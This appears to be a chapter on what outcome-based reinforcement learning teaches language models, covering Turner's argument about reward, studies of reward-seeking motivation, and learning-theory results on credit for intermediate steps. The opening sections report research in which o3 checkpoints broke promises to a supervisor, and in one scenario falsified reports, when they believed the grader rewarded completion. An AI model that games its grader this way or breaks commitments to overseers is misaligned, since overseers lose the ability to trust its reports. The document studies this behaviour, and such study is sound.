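In algorithms such as REINFORCE and PPO, reward is a multiplier in the update, and the network doesn't receive it as an input. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded actions, and that what the system ends up pursuing depends on what those computations were. He said it was therefore a mistake to describe a model in training as wanting reward, as people often do. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Turner for the related point that a model can reliably earn high reward without having any concept of reward.

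Turner gives the example of a robot being trained to put rubbish in a bin. Each time it does so, its trainer presses a button that triggers an update. The updates strengthen the robot's tendencies to recognise rubbish, pick it up and find the bin. Later the robot becomes clever enough to work out what the button does and could press it itself. But training has never strengthened a tendency to act to get the button pressed, so Turner sees no particular reason to expect the robot to press it.

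Reward can also be described as a form of selection rather than an incentive. A plant breeder who keeps seed from the tallest plants gets taller plants, though no plant grew tall in order to be chosen. Similarly, a model writes an answer, a separate program scores it, and training uses the score to alter the model, which starts the next question with no memory of that score.

Selection can't separate things that always occur together. Højmark and colleagues mention a well-known game-playing system that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin it was rewarded for. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end, so running right and going for the coin earned the same reward. The rule "get reward" also fits the training data perfectly, as does any other rule that produces the same actions.

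*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted to an online forum, reports an objection to Turner's argument from the writer Gwern, who says that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. A system that predicts the reward of each possible plan and carries out the one with the highest prediction pursues reward in a plain sense. The usual RLVR algorithms don't plan like this, so the objection applies to them only if the network learns to do so internally.

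A second reply accepts Turner's account of the mechanism but disputes the conclusion he draws from it. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris argue in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* that several quite different motivations would produce behaviour that reinforcement learning favours. One is reasoning about what the grader will reward, which has an advantage over most habits because it is useful on almost any task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that satisfying the grader's criteria is a simple goal that leads directly to high scores. A system with an unrelated long-term goal would first have to work out that scoring well now would serve that goal later.

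*Physics of RL* presents a toy model of this, similar to the example of A and H. Each rollout either reasons about reward or doesn't, and the more successful kind becomes more common. The habit of working out what earns reward carries over from one task to the next, even though skills learned on the first may be useless on the second. In the simulations, reward-seeking comes to dominate once the training tasks are varied enough, and the rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs. These results assume that reward-seeking rollouts score better on average from the start. The author calls other assumptions unrealistic too, including that all rollouts fall into two kinds.

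Turner has since accepted part of this reply. In 2022 he assumed that a system would have no thoughts about reward early in training, so training would have none to strengthen. But language models are trained on text about reinforcement learning before they undergo it. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did then, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

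Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI experimented on saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. They trained one version of each copy on invented documents in which the automated grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another version on documents with the two preferences swapped. Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task.

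A copy of the model from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time after seeing documents in which the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time after seeing documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. For an early copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late copy's rate was already close to 87% before it saw any documents, so most of the documents' effect was to make it honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The researchers also tested harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the grader's influence grew during the run relative to that of users and leadership, while the balance between users and leadership changed comparatively little.

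This is good evidence that outcome training can strengthen a tendency to do what the grader seems to want, but it comes from a single run of one family of models, and the invented documents may have changed more than the beliefs they targeted. Turner's stricter test is whether a system would reliably leave a task undone to get reward rather than finish it for no reward. The late model came close to this when the documents said the grader rewarded honesty, since it usually kept its promise even though that meant failing the task. It was similarly sensitive to the grader in a second scenario, about falsifying reports, but two scenarios can't show how reliably a model would make such choices.

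Competing motivations can look identical in training. A model that writes honest reports because it values accuracy would earn the same scores as one that does so because graders check for it, and REINFORCE would strengthen both. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that very similar behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in use, depending on what motivated it. It also concedes that the selection model leaves out the effect of a system reflecting on its own motives.

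## When rewarding final answers builds correct intermediate steps

Premise 4, that partial progress is rewarded, can fail in a long solution because an early step may help only once the later steps are reliable. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) worked out when the premise holds in a simplified model of reasoning, and found that this depends on both the base model and the problem.

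### Reasoning as a series of choices

In this setting, a model solves a problem in a fixed number of steps, *S*. At each step it picks one operation from a fixed list, which writes the next token based on the text so far. The model can already perform every operation, but it has to learn which one to use at each step from a verifier that gives a single score to the finished rollout.

The task-advantage ratio of an operation at a given step is

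ρ = P(success if the model picks it) / P(success if the model picks something else).

Their Theorem 5.2 gives the average effect of one update on the operation's logit, the raw score that a network converts into a probability. Apart from a constant, the change is

P(picked | success) × (1 − P(picked)) × (1 − 1/ρ).

The first two factors are never negative, so the last one decides the direction. A ratio of 2 gives +0.5, a ratio of 1 gives zero, and a ratio of 0.5 gives −1. (If the operation never leads to success, the ratio is zero and the update simply pushes the operation down.)

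An update on successful rollouts pushes an operation up according to its share of the successes and down according to its share of all rollouts. Bayes' rule turns the difference between those shares into the expression above, which completes the proof. In the earlier example, the useful step A raised success from 30% to 60%, so the ratio is 2 and the expression comes to 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 16.7%. The Price equation gave the same figure for the rise in A's share.

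Now suppose that the correct operation at every step has a ratio of at least 1 + α and every other operation has a ratio below 1. Barzilai and colleagues call this a uniform task advantage with margin α when it holds for the base model and for every policy that picks each correct operation at least as often as the base model does. Theorem 5.4 guarantees that, under this condition, training will with high probability reach any chosen level of accuracy below 100%. The number of updates grows roughly with the square of the chain length. Going from 10 steps to 20 therefore takes a little over four times as many updates, even though, with two operations to choose from at each step, the number of possible sequences rises from about 1,000 to about a million. Training takes longer if the margin is small or if the base model rarely picks one of the correct operations.

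These results rest on several assumptions:

- The operations are fixed. Training changes how often the model uses each one, but not how well it performs them.
- Steps do not interfere. Each step has its own adjustable numbers, and the chance of picking an operation depends on the position in the chain, whatever the model has written so far.
- The correct sequence always passes the verifier, and no two operations ever write the same token at the same point.
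- Training uses successes only. For each prompt, the trainer keeps sampling until an attempt succeeds, and applies no penalty for straying from the base model.

The assumption about interference removes much of the hitchhiking problem. It makes choices at different steps independent, so an idle operation can't come to occur regularly with a useful one, as the habit H did. The assumption about successes obscures how many attempts training takes, because the theorem counts updates but not the failed attempts between successes.

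### Hidden parity and recoverable errors

In the hidden-parity problem, the model is given *d* numbers, each +1 or −1, and has to output the product of a secret subset of them. It goes through the numbers in order, multiplying each into a running product or skipping it. The verifier checks the final product. Suppose the base model makes every choice by coin flip.

A wrong subset gives the right product half the time. Its product equals the correct one multiplied by all the numbers that appear in only one of the two subsets, and those numbers are equally likely to multiply to +1 or −1. A model that makes nine out of ten choices correctly therefore scores 50%, the same as a model that gets all ten wrong.

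If the model makes one particular choice correctly, there is a 1/2^(*d*−1) probability that all the other choices are correct too, in which case it is certain to succeed. Otherwise it succeeds half the time. Its overall chance of success is therefore ½(1 + 1/2^(*d*−1)), compared with ½ if it gets that one choice wrong. The ratio of these chances is 1 + 1/2^(*d*−1), so the margin α is 1/2^(*d*−1). With ten numbers, α is 1/512, or about 0.002, and a correct choice raises the chance of success from 50% to about 50.1%. By the clinical-trial standard used earlier, detecting that difference would take about four million rollouts with the correct choice and four million without it.

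In parity problems, half of all attempts earn a reward, but the rewards provide almost no information about which choices were right. Barzilai and colleagues note that parity is hard for many learning methods, and cite earlier proofs that it becomes easy when the trainer also supervises the intermediate steps. They don't expect many real reasoning problems to be like this, because a wrong step in a calculation usually makes a correct answer less likely.

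The second case has that property. Each wrong operation multiplies the chance of passing the verifier by λ, which is between 0 and 1, so a rollout with three mistakes passes with probability λ³. Picking the correct operation at one step instead of a wrong one makes success 1/λ times as likely, whatever happens at the other steps. The margin α is therefore 1/λ − 1. If the model recovers from half of its mistakes, α is 1. If it recovers from 90% of them, α is about 0.11. When λ varies between steps, the smallest margin applies. The margin doesn't depend on the chain's length, so the number of updates grows only with roughly the square of the length.

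The number of attempts can still grow exponentially. The following figures assume the base model picks the correct operation half the time at each step.

| Problem | Initial success, 10 steps | Initial success, 50 steps | Margin α, 10 steps | Margin α, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden parity | 50% | 50% | 0.002 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Recovers from 50% of errors | 5.6% | 1 in 1.8 million | 1 | 1 |
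| Recovers from 1% of errors | 0.1% | 1 in 700 trillion | 99 | 99 |

A large margin does not help if the trainer never sees a success. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this exponential decline in success the "Multiplicative Barrier", and argues that models overcome it by becoming more reliable on problems they can already solve. For the 50-step problem in the middle row, if practice on other problems raised the chance of a correct operation at each step from 50% to 90%, the chance of success would rise from 1 in 1.8 million to about 1 in 13.

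Rewarding final answers can build correct intermediate steps when getting one step right noticeably raises the chance of a correct answer, even while the other steps are unreliable, and when correct answers are common enough to turn up in sampling. Long parity problems fail the first condition, and long chains of steps where any error ruins the answer fail the second.

### A base model on the wrong side of one-third

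Training can go wrong even in the third case, which is tiny. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits, each 1 or 2. Writing 1 twice is always correct, writing 2 twice is correct only if the prompt was 1, and writing one of each is always wrong. In this setting the model can't adapt its choice to the prompt, so the best policy is to always write 1, which succeeds every time, while always writing 2 succeeds half the time.

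Let *p* be the probability that the model writes 1 at each step. If it writes 1 at one step, it succeeds only if it also writes 1 at the other, which happens with probability *p*. If it writes 2, it needs another 2 and a prompt of 1, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)/2. The task-advantage ratio for writing 1 is therefore

ρ = *p* / ((1 − *p*)/2) = 2*p*/(1 − *p*).

The ratio is greater than 1 only if *p* is greater than one-third. At *p* = 0.4 the ratio is 1.33, so training makes the model more likely to write 1, which raises the ratio further, until the model succeeds 100% of the time. At *p* = 0.3 the ratio is about 0.86, so training makes the model less likely to write 1, which lowers the ratio further, until the model always writes 2 twice and succeeds 50% of the time.

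The two models are hard to tell apart at the start because their overall success rates, given by *p*² + (1 − *p*)²/2, are 34% for *p* = 0.4 and 33.5% for *p* = 0.3. Success also rises throughout training for both, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement even in the model heading for the worse solution.

The model doesn't reach the better policy because no rewarded route leads there from its present habits. Bad luck in sampling isn't the cause, since the proof assumes unlimited batches. Nor is a lack of variation, since the model with *p* = 0.3 writes 1 twice in 9% of its rollouts. The credit is also accurate, because writing 1 lowers this model's chance of success, given how it usually continues.

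The trap depends on the model being unable to take the prompt into account. If a network's output could vary separately for each prompt, training would lead it to write 1 twice after a 2, because nothing else succeeds there. Language models can respond to their prompts, although shared weights limit how independently they treat different ones. The example proves that training can get stuck even when samples are plentiful, but it doesn't show how often that happens in practice.

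### Digital organisms and a ladder of functions

A related puzzle in evolutionary biology is how selection could produce a complex organ that is useless until most of its parts are in place. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied this in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003) using Avida, software in which small computer programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for processing time. Each population began with 3,600 identical 50-instruction programs that could copy themselves but do nothing else useful.

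A program ran faster if it produced the correct output of a logic function on 32-bit inputs. Programs could earn rewards for nine functions, from a doubling of speed for the simplest to a 32-fold increase for the hardest, EQU, which marks the positions where two inputs match. An output with even one wrong bit earned nothing, so a program got no credit for partly computing a function.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine functions earned rewards, but in none of 50 when only EQU did. The populations rewarded only for EQU failed even though they went through more variants, 21.5 million on average compared with 12.2 million, because their programs tended to be shorter and to reproduce faster. Zero out of 50 is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, still far below the 46% observed when all nine functions were rewarded.

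No single simpler function was essential to evolving EQU. The researchers also tried all 36 ways of withholding the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions, and 124 of the 360 populations still evolved it.

This is much stronger evidence of accumulation than the AIME comparison, because it includes the removal tests needed to show accumulation. In one population that the researchers traced in detail, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the function. Of those 35, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions, so EQU had grown out of code that was already useful.

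Not every step toward EQU raised fitness. In the same population, the mutation just before EQU knocked out one of the simplest functions and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. A strict mutate-and-keep search would have rejected the harmful change, and gradient training would have pushed against a step like it, since its ratio was below 1 at the time. In Avida, two programs carried the mutation, which was enough for the next mutation to make it advantageous.

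Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that could be built from simpler useful ones, and replied that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. Training a model only on problems far beyond its ability is closer to the experiment that rewarded only EQU, unless those problems also reward partial competence.

### Can easier problems supply the path?

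A developer can try to build such a ladder by adding easier problems to the training set, still scoring only the final answers. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, prove that adding easier problems can make the difference between efficient learning and almost none. Their model is given the links of two chains of *n* points in arbitrary order and a starting point on one chain, and must name that chain's last point. An efficient solution follows the links forward one at a time. The base model is slightly more likely to move forward than back, but it sometimes jumps to a distant point. After such a jump it is equally likely to finish at either end, so when the starting point is far from the end, the answer is close to a coin toss whatever the first move was. When the starting point is near the end, a single correct move can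 settle the answer.

If a fixed share of the training problems start within a fixed distance of the end of the chain, the time needed to learn the method grows with about the square of *n*, and the learned method works from any starting point. The theorem also places a condition on the mix of easy and hard problems, which the researchers think their proof may not need. If every problem starts at least a certain fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with *n*.

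Easy problems help here because the network uses the same weights to move forward at every point in a chain, so practice near the end also improves moves near the beginning. Barzilai and colleagues assume that steps don't interfere with each other, which rules out this benefit as well as the harm from interference.

The proof covers a simplified network with one layer, but Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with three billion weights, to solve systems of arithmetic equations. They rated each problem's difficulty by the amount of reasoning it required, and tested the model on level 15 problems. A model trained only on level 15 got 52.9% right. One trained on a mixture of levels 1 to 15 got 96.2%, and one that had never seen a problem above level 10 still got 91.6%. Easy problems also helped when the researchers held constant the number of difficulty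 levels, the share of the hardest problems and the amount of training, so variety alone doesn't explain the advantage. Training on very easy problems alone didn't work. The model trained only on hard problems still got about half right, so its failure was much milder than the one in the theorem.

Easy problems also have to require the same skills as the hard ones. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, a model with 1.5 billion weights had to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped network to the tip of one of its branches. It never succeeded on stars with ten branches of ten points each, even after training with any of four methods. Two of those methods credit each step by sampling continuations to estimate how much the step changes the chance of success. If every continuation fails, the estimate is zero both before and after each step, so no step earns credit.

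Mixing in an equal number of stars with five branches of five points let the model solve the large stars, with no change to the training algorithm. Two other kinds of easy star didn't help. With two branches of five points, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering. With five branches of two points, it learned to look the answer up directly in the list of links and never had to backtrack. Both shortcuts earned full reward on the easy half of the training set and nothing on the hard half.

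Another option is to give partial credit on the hard problem itself. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) studied programming problems for which no sampled program passed every test. Training failed when it rewarded only programs that passed all the tests. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed brought early progress that soon levelled off, but training succeeded when it started with this reward and then switched to the stricter one. Progress on partial credit alone may have levelled off because a program can pass several tests by handling simple inputs, without containing much of the general solution.

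A trainer could also score the reasoning steps directly. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) compared these process rewards with outcome rewards in small language models, and found that models trained on outcomes alone wrote fewer steps that matched the reference reasoning. This is weak evidence that process rewards improve reasoning, because the comparison used only 45 questions and the process reward rewarded models for the same kind of match.

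Some training problems make good intermediate steps more useful for reaching a correct answer, even if the problems are no easier. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, gave a model with seven billion weights short functions that transform strings of digits, and asked it for two inputs that would produce a given output. The model could work backwards through the function or guess whole inputs and check them. After training on outcomes alone, it worked backwards in 85% of its answers to problems as hard as those it had trained on, but in less than half of its answers on most of the harder sets. Adding training problems with exactly one valid input made working backwards much more common on the harder sets, even though the added problems were not clearly harder or easier than the originals. Allowing fewer tokens per answer also made it more common. Pang and Wang's explanation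 is that a step of working backwards raises the chance of success more than a guess does, because it rules out many candidates at once instead of one.

### What a direct measurement would involve

Pang and Wang's explanation depends on how much each token changes the chance of success, but they do not measure those changes in their trained models. Barzilai and colleagues leave open whether anyone can measure or predict the task-advantage ratio in a real language model.

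In principle, a researcher could stop a rollout just before a step, force the step in some continuations and forbid it in others, and compare the success rates. Some training methods already do part of this. VinePPO, one of the four methods that failed on the large stars, samples continuations before and after each step to estimate how much the step helped. On small stars, where the model started at about 20% success, it learned in fewer updates with VinePPO than with ordinary outcome training.

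Testing the theorem's condition would take considerably more work. Researchers would have to decide when two differently worded passages count as the same step, and which steps belong to the correct solution when a problem has several. They would also have to repeat the measurements during training, because the guarantee holds only if the advantage persists as the policy changes. Nobody appears to have done this for a large language model, so it is plausible but untested that ordinary reasoning problems are more like the recoverable-error case than like parity. The answer probably varies by task. Yu and colleagues found that on advanced geometry, for example, outcome training tended to produce concrete calculations that a reader could check and that the model's answer depended on, but this did not happen on every task.

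## What reinforcement learning theory guarantees from outcomes alone

The guarantee Barzilai and colleagues proved depends on ratios that nobody has yet checked in a large language model. Other results in learning theory require much less, and the simplest requires no information about how the task works.

### Choosing the best of many candidates

A developer has *N* fixed policies and wants the best one. She runs each policy on *m* randomly drawn problems, scores every attempt between 0 and 1, and keeps the policy with the highest average. Luck can make an average misleading. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that one policy's average is off by more than ε to 2*e*^(−2*m*ε²). The chance that this happens to at least one of the *N* policies is at most *N* times as large. To keep that chance below δ, she needs

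*m* ≥ ln(2*N*/δ) / (2ε²).

With ε and δ both at 0.05, this comes to about 2,120 attempts per policy for a thousand candidates and about 3,500 for a million. The number grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of *N*. If every average is accurate to within 5 percentage points, the policy she picks is at most 10 points worse than the best candidate, because its average may be up to 5 points too high and the best candidate's up to 5 points too low.

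The proof uses only the candidates' scores, so the candidates could be recipes, circuits or neural networks, and the developer need not know anything about what they do. Zhang and colleagues selected in this way when they kept the saved copy of their model that did best on held-out problems.

The guarantee covers only the average score, so a policy that scores 90% might fail every problem of one particular kind. It also covers only the conditions of the test. More trials on the same patch of silicon would have made Thompson's scores more precise without showing how the circuit would behave on another chip. Finally, the guarantee requires the candidates to be fixed before the test. If a developer uses the results to design new candidates and then tests those on the same problems, their average scores can be too high.

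Testing also requires running every candidate. A network with a billion weights of 16 bits each has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings. By the formula, about 2.2 trillion test problems would be enough to compare them all, but no computer could run more than a tiny fraction of the candidates. The data needed to recognise a good policy can therefore be far smaller than the computation needed to find one.

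### Learning with and without a model of the world

Reinforcement learning uses earlier results to decide what to try next, so it doesn't have to test every candidate. A model-based learner uses those results to predict how the world responds to each action, then plans with the predictions. The chemical plant controller, for example, might learn how temperature and pressure respond to the valve and calculate when to open it. A model-free learner directly adjusts its policy or its estimates of how much reward each action leads to. It could learn that opening the valve early increases reward, without predicting any temperatures. REINFORCE and GRPO are both model-free.

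The two kinds of learner differ most when the goal changes. If the plant's owner decides to save energy instead of raising the yield, a model-based controller can reuse its predictions to make a new plan, while a model-free one generally has to go back to trial and error. But a model-based learner isn't necessarily easier for people to understand, because its predictions may come from a network that nobody can interpret.

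When a language model answers a question, each token it writes is added to the end of the text. The model doesn't have to learn that rule, only which answers the verifier will accept. The distinction between learning how the world responds and learning what is accepted matters more when a model uses tools or deals with people, because it can't predict their responses with certainty.

The basic convergence result for policy gradients is that, if the steps are small and the gradient estimates accurate enough, training settles where no small change to the weights would noticeably raise the average score. The policy at that point can be much worse than the best one, as it was for the base model that ended up always writing 2. A stronger result is that a policy that stores separate numbers for every situation approaches the best policy, provided the gradients are exact and training reaches every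 situation. This result doesn't apply to neural networks, because they share weights between situations. Even where it does apply, getting close to the best policy can take an enormous number of updates.

### A lock with 20 turns

A lock that opens only after the right sequence of 20 left or right turns has 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. If the lock gives no sign until it opens, a failed attempt rules out only the sequence tried. No search method can then do better, on average, than trying the sequences one by one without repeating any. Even a perfect model of how the lock responds to each turn wouldn't help. Someone who knew how the manufacturer chooses its combinations could do better, but that knowledge comes from outside the trials.

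The lock becomes easy if it gives partial credit:

| Feedback after each attempt | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| Whether the lock opened | About 524,000 on average |
| How many turns were right | 21 at most |
| Which turns were right | 2 at most |

Mutate-and-keep search is good enough for the second row. It changes one turn at a time and keeps each change that raises the count.

Policy gradients also work on the lock that gives no partial credit, though very slowly. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number for each turn and starts by choosing every turn with a coin flip. The gradient for each number is the chance of opening the lock multiplied by the chance of getting that turn wrong, which is initially about one in two million. The gradient always points towards the right turn, so a policy trained with exact gradients will eventually open the lock almost every time. With a step size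 of 1, this takes roughly 240,000 updates. For more than 95% of them, the policy fails on over 99.99% of its attempts, so its score would look flat.

A real trainer has to estimate the gradient from samples. A batch of 1,000 rollouts has about a 0.1% chance of containing a success, and without one the weights don't change. The task-advantage ratio of every correct turn is infinite, so the only difficulty is finding a first success.

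### When a total can replace step-by-step scores

The lock that counts correct turns gives an outcome reward, because the score comes only at the end, but the score still contains a good deal of information about the steps. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove a general result of this kind in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* for offline learning, where the learner gets a fixed set of recorded rollouts and can't try anything new. Each record includes a total reward, the sum of hidden rewards for the individual steps.

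Their method divides the records in half. It uses the first half to find step rewards that add up to the recorded totals as closely as possible. It then uses these to fill in the missing step rewards in the second half, and passes the result to any algorithm that expects step rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted rewards misjudge the average total of any given policy by no more than a constant times

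*H*^(3/2) √(*C* ln(*K*/δ) / *n*),

where the total lies between 0 and 1, *H* is the number of steps, *n* the number of records and *K* the number of reward functions the learner considers. The remaining quantity, *C*, describes coverage. For every situation and action, it compares how often the policy in question would get there with how often the recorded rollouts did, and takes the largest ratio. For random attempts at the counting lock, *C* is only 2, because the right action at each turn appears in half of the records. The complete right sequence appears in about one record in a million, but the bound doesn't depend on that.

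If many rollouts pass through the same situation between two errors in the fitted rewards, the errors can't cancel out in all of them. For example, the fit might overvalue one action at step 3 and undervalue another at step 12, and still match the total for a rollout that contains both. But what happens after a given situation doesn't depend on how the rollout got there, so some rollouts will contain only one of the two actions, and their fitted rewards won't add up to the recorded total.

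This argument fails for the lock that shows only whether it opened. The last turn earns a reward only if all the earlier ones were right, so a description of the situation has to include whether every turn so far was right. Random attempts rarely reach the last turn without a mistake, so *C* rises to about a million.

Language models have a similar problem, because the situation is the whole text so far and two rollouts that differ in one token never reach the same situation again. Discussing direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains models on comparisons between answers, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that covering every situation then means covering whole rollouts. They still suggest that if process rewards work better in practice, the reason is probably a weakness in current algorithms. Their theorem gives that suggestion little support for language models. It would give more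 if the network treated many differently worded texts as the same situation, but someone would have to show that it does.

The same paper also shows that outcomes can supply step rewards. These rewards are often expensive because a person who knows what a good step looks like has to judge each one. A trainer can instead estimate each action's advantage by sampling continuations, as VinePPO does. The advantages along a rollout add up, on average, to the new policy's improvement over the old one, so a policy that maximises their expected sum also maximises the original reward. Some trainers use the expected final reward as the step reward, which can lead to the wrong policy, by a margin of at least one-third in an example that Jia and colleagues construct. This happens because adding up expected future rewards counts a late reward again at every earlier step, which distorts the comparison between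 policies.

### When every step has to succeed

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out more exactly how much extra data is needed when only total rewards are available. When rewards add up and coverage is good, the number of rollouts needed to get within ε of the best total grows in proportion to *H*⁴/ε², where *H* is the number of steps. No algorithm can improve on this except for logarithmic factors. The comparable figure for learning from step rewards is *H*³/ε², so a 20-step problem takes roughly 20 times as many rollouts with totals alone. Their hard example has no random events, two actions per step and good coverage, so the extra rollouts are needed only because many rewards are combined into one number. They also show that pairwise comparisons between rollouts can replace the totals. The amount of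 data needed then grows with *H* in the same way, apart from constants that reflect how noisy the comparisons are.

Ren and Xie, however, describe a family of problems in which a rollout earns a reward only if every step succeeds. There is one problem for each string of *H* binary digits, like the possible combinations for the lock. Any offline learner may need on the order of 2^*H* rollouts, even though nothing in the problem is random and each correct action is common in the data. For 20 steps, their bound implies that any learner with up to about 262,000 rollouts will fall at least one-eighth short of the best success rate, on average, on some problem in the family.

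They also propose a coefficient that measures how much information an outcome hides. It compares the difference between two sets of step rewards with the difference between the resulting outcomes, and takes the worst case over all such pairs. Both differences are squared and averaged over the recorded rollouts. For random attempts at the 20-turn lock, the coefficient is 1 when the score counts correct turns and about 10 million when it records only whether the lock opened. If this coefficient and a related one are small, and the scoring rule has a suitable structure, the amount of data needed no longer grows exponentially.

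Many RLVR tasks lie between these cases, because the score is all-or-nothing but a model can often recover from a mistake. The lower bounds rule out a general guarantee of efficient learning from final answers, but ordinary problems may be easier to learn than the lock.

### When the learner chooses what to try

An online learner collects its own data, so its success depends on coverability, a property of the problem, rather than on somebody else's records. Coverability is good when one fixed mixture of situations and actions would reasonably cover every policy the learner might consider. This typically happens when different policies keep passing through the same situations.

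In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), the number of rollouts needed to get within ε of the best policy is about

*C* *d* *H*³ / ε²,

leaving out logarithmic factors. Here *C* measures coverability (a smaller number is better) and *d* measures how rich a set of reward and value functions the learner considers. A value function estimates how much reward is still to come. The algorithm is model-free, so it doesn't try to predict the world's responses. After each batch of rollouts, it looks for a reward function and a value function that together fit the results well and are as optimistic as possible, then tries the policy they recommend. If the optimism was mistaken, the next results reveal it.

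The theorem requires the learner's set of candidates to contain the true functions, or close approximations, and to remain adequate when the learner looks one step ahead. Finding the most optimistic pair can take an impractical amount of computation, although the procedure is simpler when the world responds predictably. The theorem concerns how much data is enough. Ordinary RLVR training does not use this algorithm.

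Chen and colleagues also show how a more obvious method, which settles on a reward function before planning, can get stuck. Suppose the first step is always worth 0.20, and at the second step action A is worth 0.20 and action B is worth 0.19. The best total is 0.40. A learner that has only tried B has seen totals of 0.39. The true rewards fit this data perfectly, but so do rewards of 0 for the first step, 0.38 for A and 0.39 for B. If the learner settles on these wrong rewards before planning, it never tries A and never finds its mistake. The loss is only 0.01, but more data of the same kind would never remove it. Choosing the reward and value functions together, with optimism, avoids this problem.

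Step rewards can still have an enormous advantage, even in a problem with only two steps. In a construction by Chen and colleagues, the learner picks one direction from a very large set in *d*-dimensional space, and a hidden direction *v* is the best choice. If *x* measures how closely the chosen direction matches *v*, the two step rewards are

first step: (1 + *x* + bonus) / 3,

second step: (1 − *x*) / 3.

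The bonus is positive only for *v* itself. A learner that sees both rewards can work its way towards *v* in about *d*²/ε² rollouts, because each reward shows how close its choice was. But *x* cancels out of the total, which is 2/3 for every direction except *v*, so a learner that sees only totals has to search for *v* among a number of candidates that grows exponentially with *d*.

This doesn't contradict the favourable theorem, because every direction leads to a different situation and the problem's coverability is very poor. The exact cancellation is artificial, but a weaker version could occur in practice if a step that makes good progress also makes the next step harder, so that the final score barely reflects the progress.

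### What the base model has to contribute

Language models rarely start reinforcement learning by answering at random. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) studied how much the efficiency of learning depends on the base model. For each possible answer, they divide the probability that the ideal policy gives it by the probability that the base model does. They use the largest of these ratios to measure the base model's coverage. A ratio of 1,000 means, roughly, that the base model has to write 1,000 answers to produce a good one by chance.

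The ideal policy in their analysis maximises the average reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. This policy multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by *e*^(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The base model therefore limits what even perfect training can achieve. If β is 0.1 and rewards run from 0 to 1, no answer can become more than about 22,000 times as likely as before. If only one answer earns a reward and the base model writes it once in a million attempts, the ideal policy writes it about 2% of the time.

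Whether coverage is necessary depends on whether the trainer is trying to limit reward checks or computation. An algorithm that seeks out informative answers can need only about *d*²/ε² reward checks however poor the coverage is, where *d* is now the number of adjustable values in the policy. But Foster and colleagues prove that unless an algorithm checks a sizeable fraction of all possible answers, its computation, measured by the number of answers it generates, is at least of the order of the coverage ratio, up to a limit set by β.

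The proof uses a problem with one hidden good answer. The learner can generate answers from the base model until the good one appears, or it can search through policy settings for one that makes the good answer likely. Both take a very long time when coverage is poor.

PPO and online DPO learn from answers generated by the current policy and have no step that encourages new kinds of answer. For online DPO, an earlier result shows that poor coverage increases both the number of reward checks and the amount of computation. Foster and colleagues offer an alternative that generates many answers from the base model but checks only those that differ enough from the ones already checked. This saves a lot of time or labour when checking is slow or requires a person. However, for each answer it gives in use, the resulting policy may have to generate a number of candidates roughly equal to the coverage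 ratio.

A further result replaces coverage of whole answers with coverage of individual tokens. If the ideal policy made each of 20 tokens twice as likely as the base model does, it would make the whole answer about a million times as likely. To benefit from token-level coverage, the learner must be able to return to partly written answers and continue from there. It also needs a representation in which the ideal policy is a simple function of features it can already observe at each token, which is a strong assumption about what the base model has learned.

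These proofs cover policies that adjust a fixed set of features, which is closer to retraining a network's last layer than the whole network. A network that changes its features during training might find good answers faster, for example by training on easier problems first, as Ran-Milo and colleagues' models did.

### What the guarantees cover

Under their stated assumptions, the theorems promise the following:

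- Enough testing identifies a policy close to the best of a fixed set.
- Gradient training with accurate gradients reaches a point that small changes can't improve, though it may be a poor one.
- Totals can replace step rewards at a moderate cost in data when the rewards add up and the data cover the relevant situations.
- An online learner can find a nearly optimal policy from outcomes if coverability is good and its set of candidate functions is adequate.

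They leave three things open:

- Mechanism. The theorems describe how well a policy scores, and do not describe the computation inside the network that produces its actions.
- Reasons. A policy that solves problems by valid reasoning and one that reaches the same answers by a shortcut are equally good by the outcome score.
- New conditions. The guarantees assume that problems in use come from the same source as those in training, though separate theorems show that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned something like a causal model.

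## Whether outcome training adds abilities and keeps them

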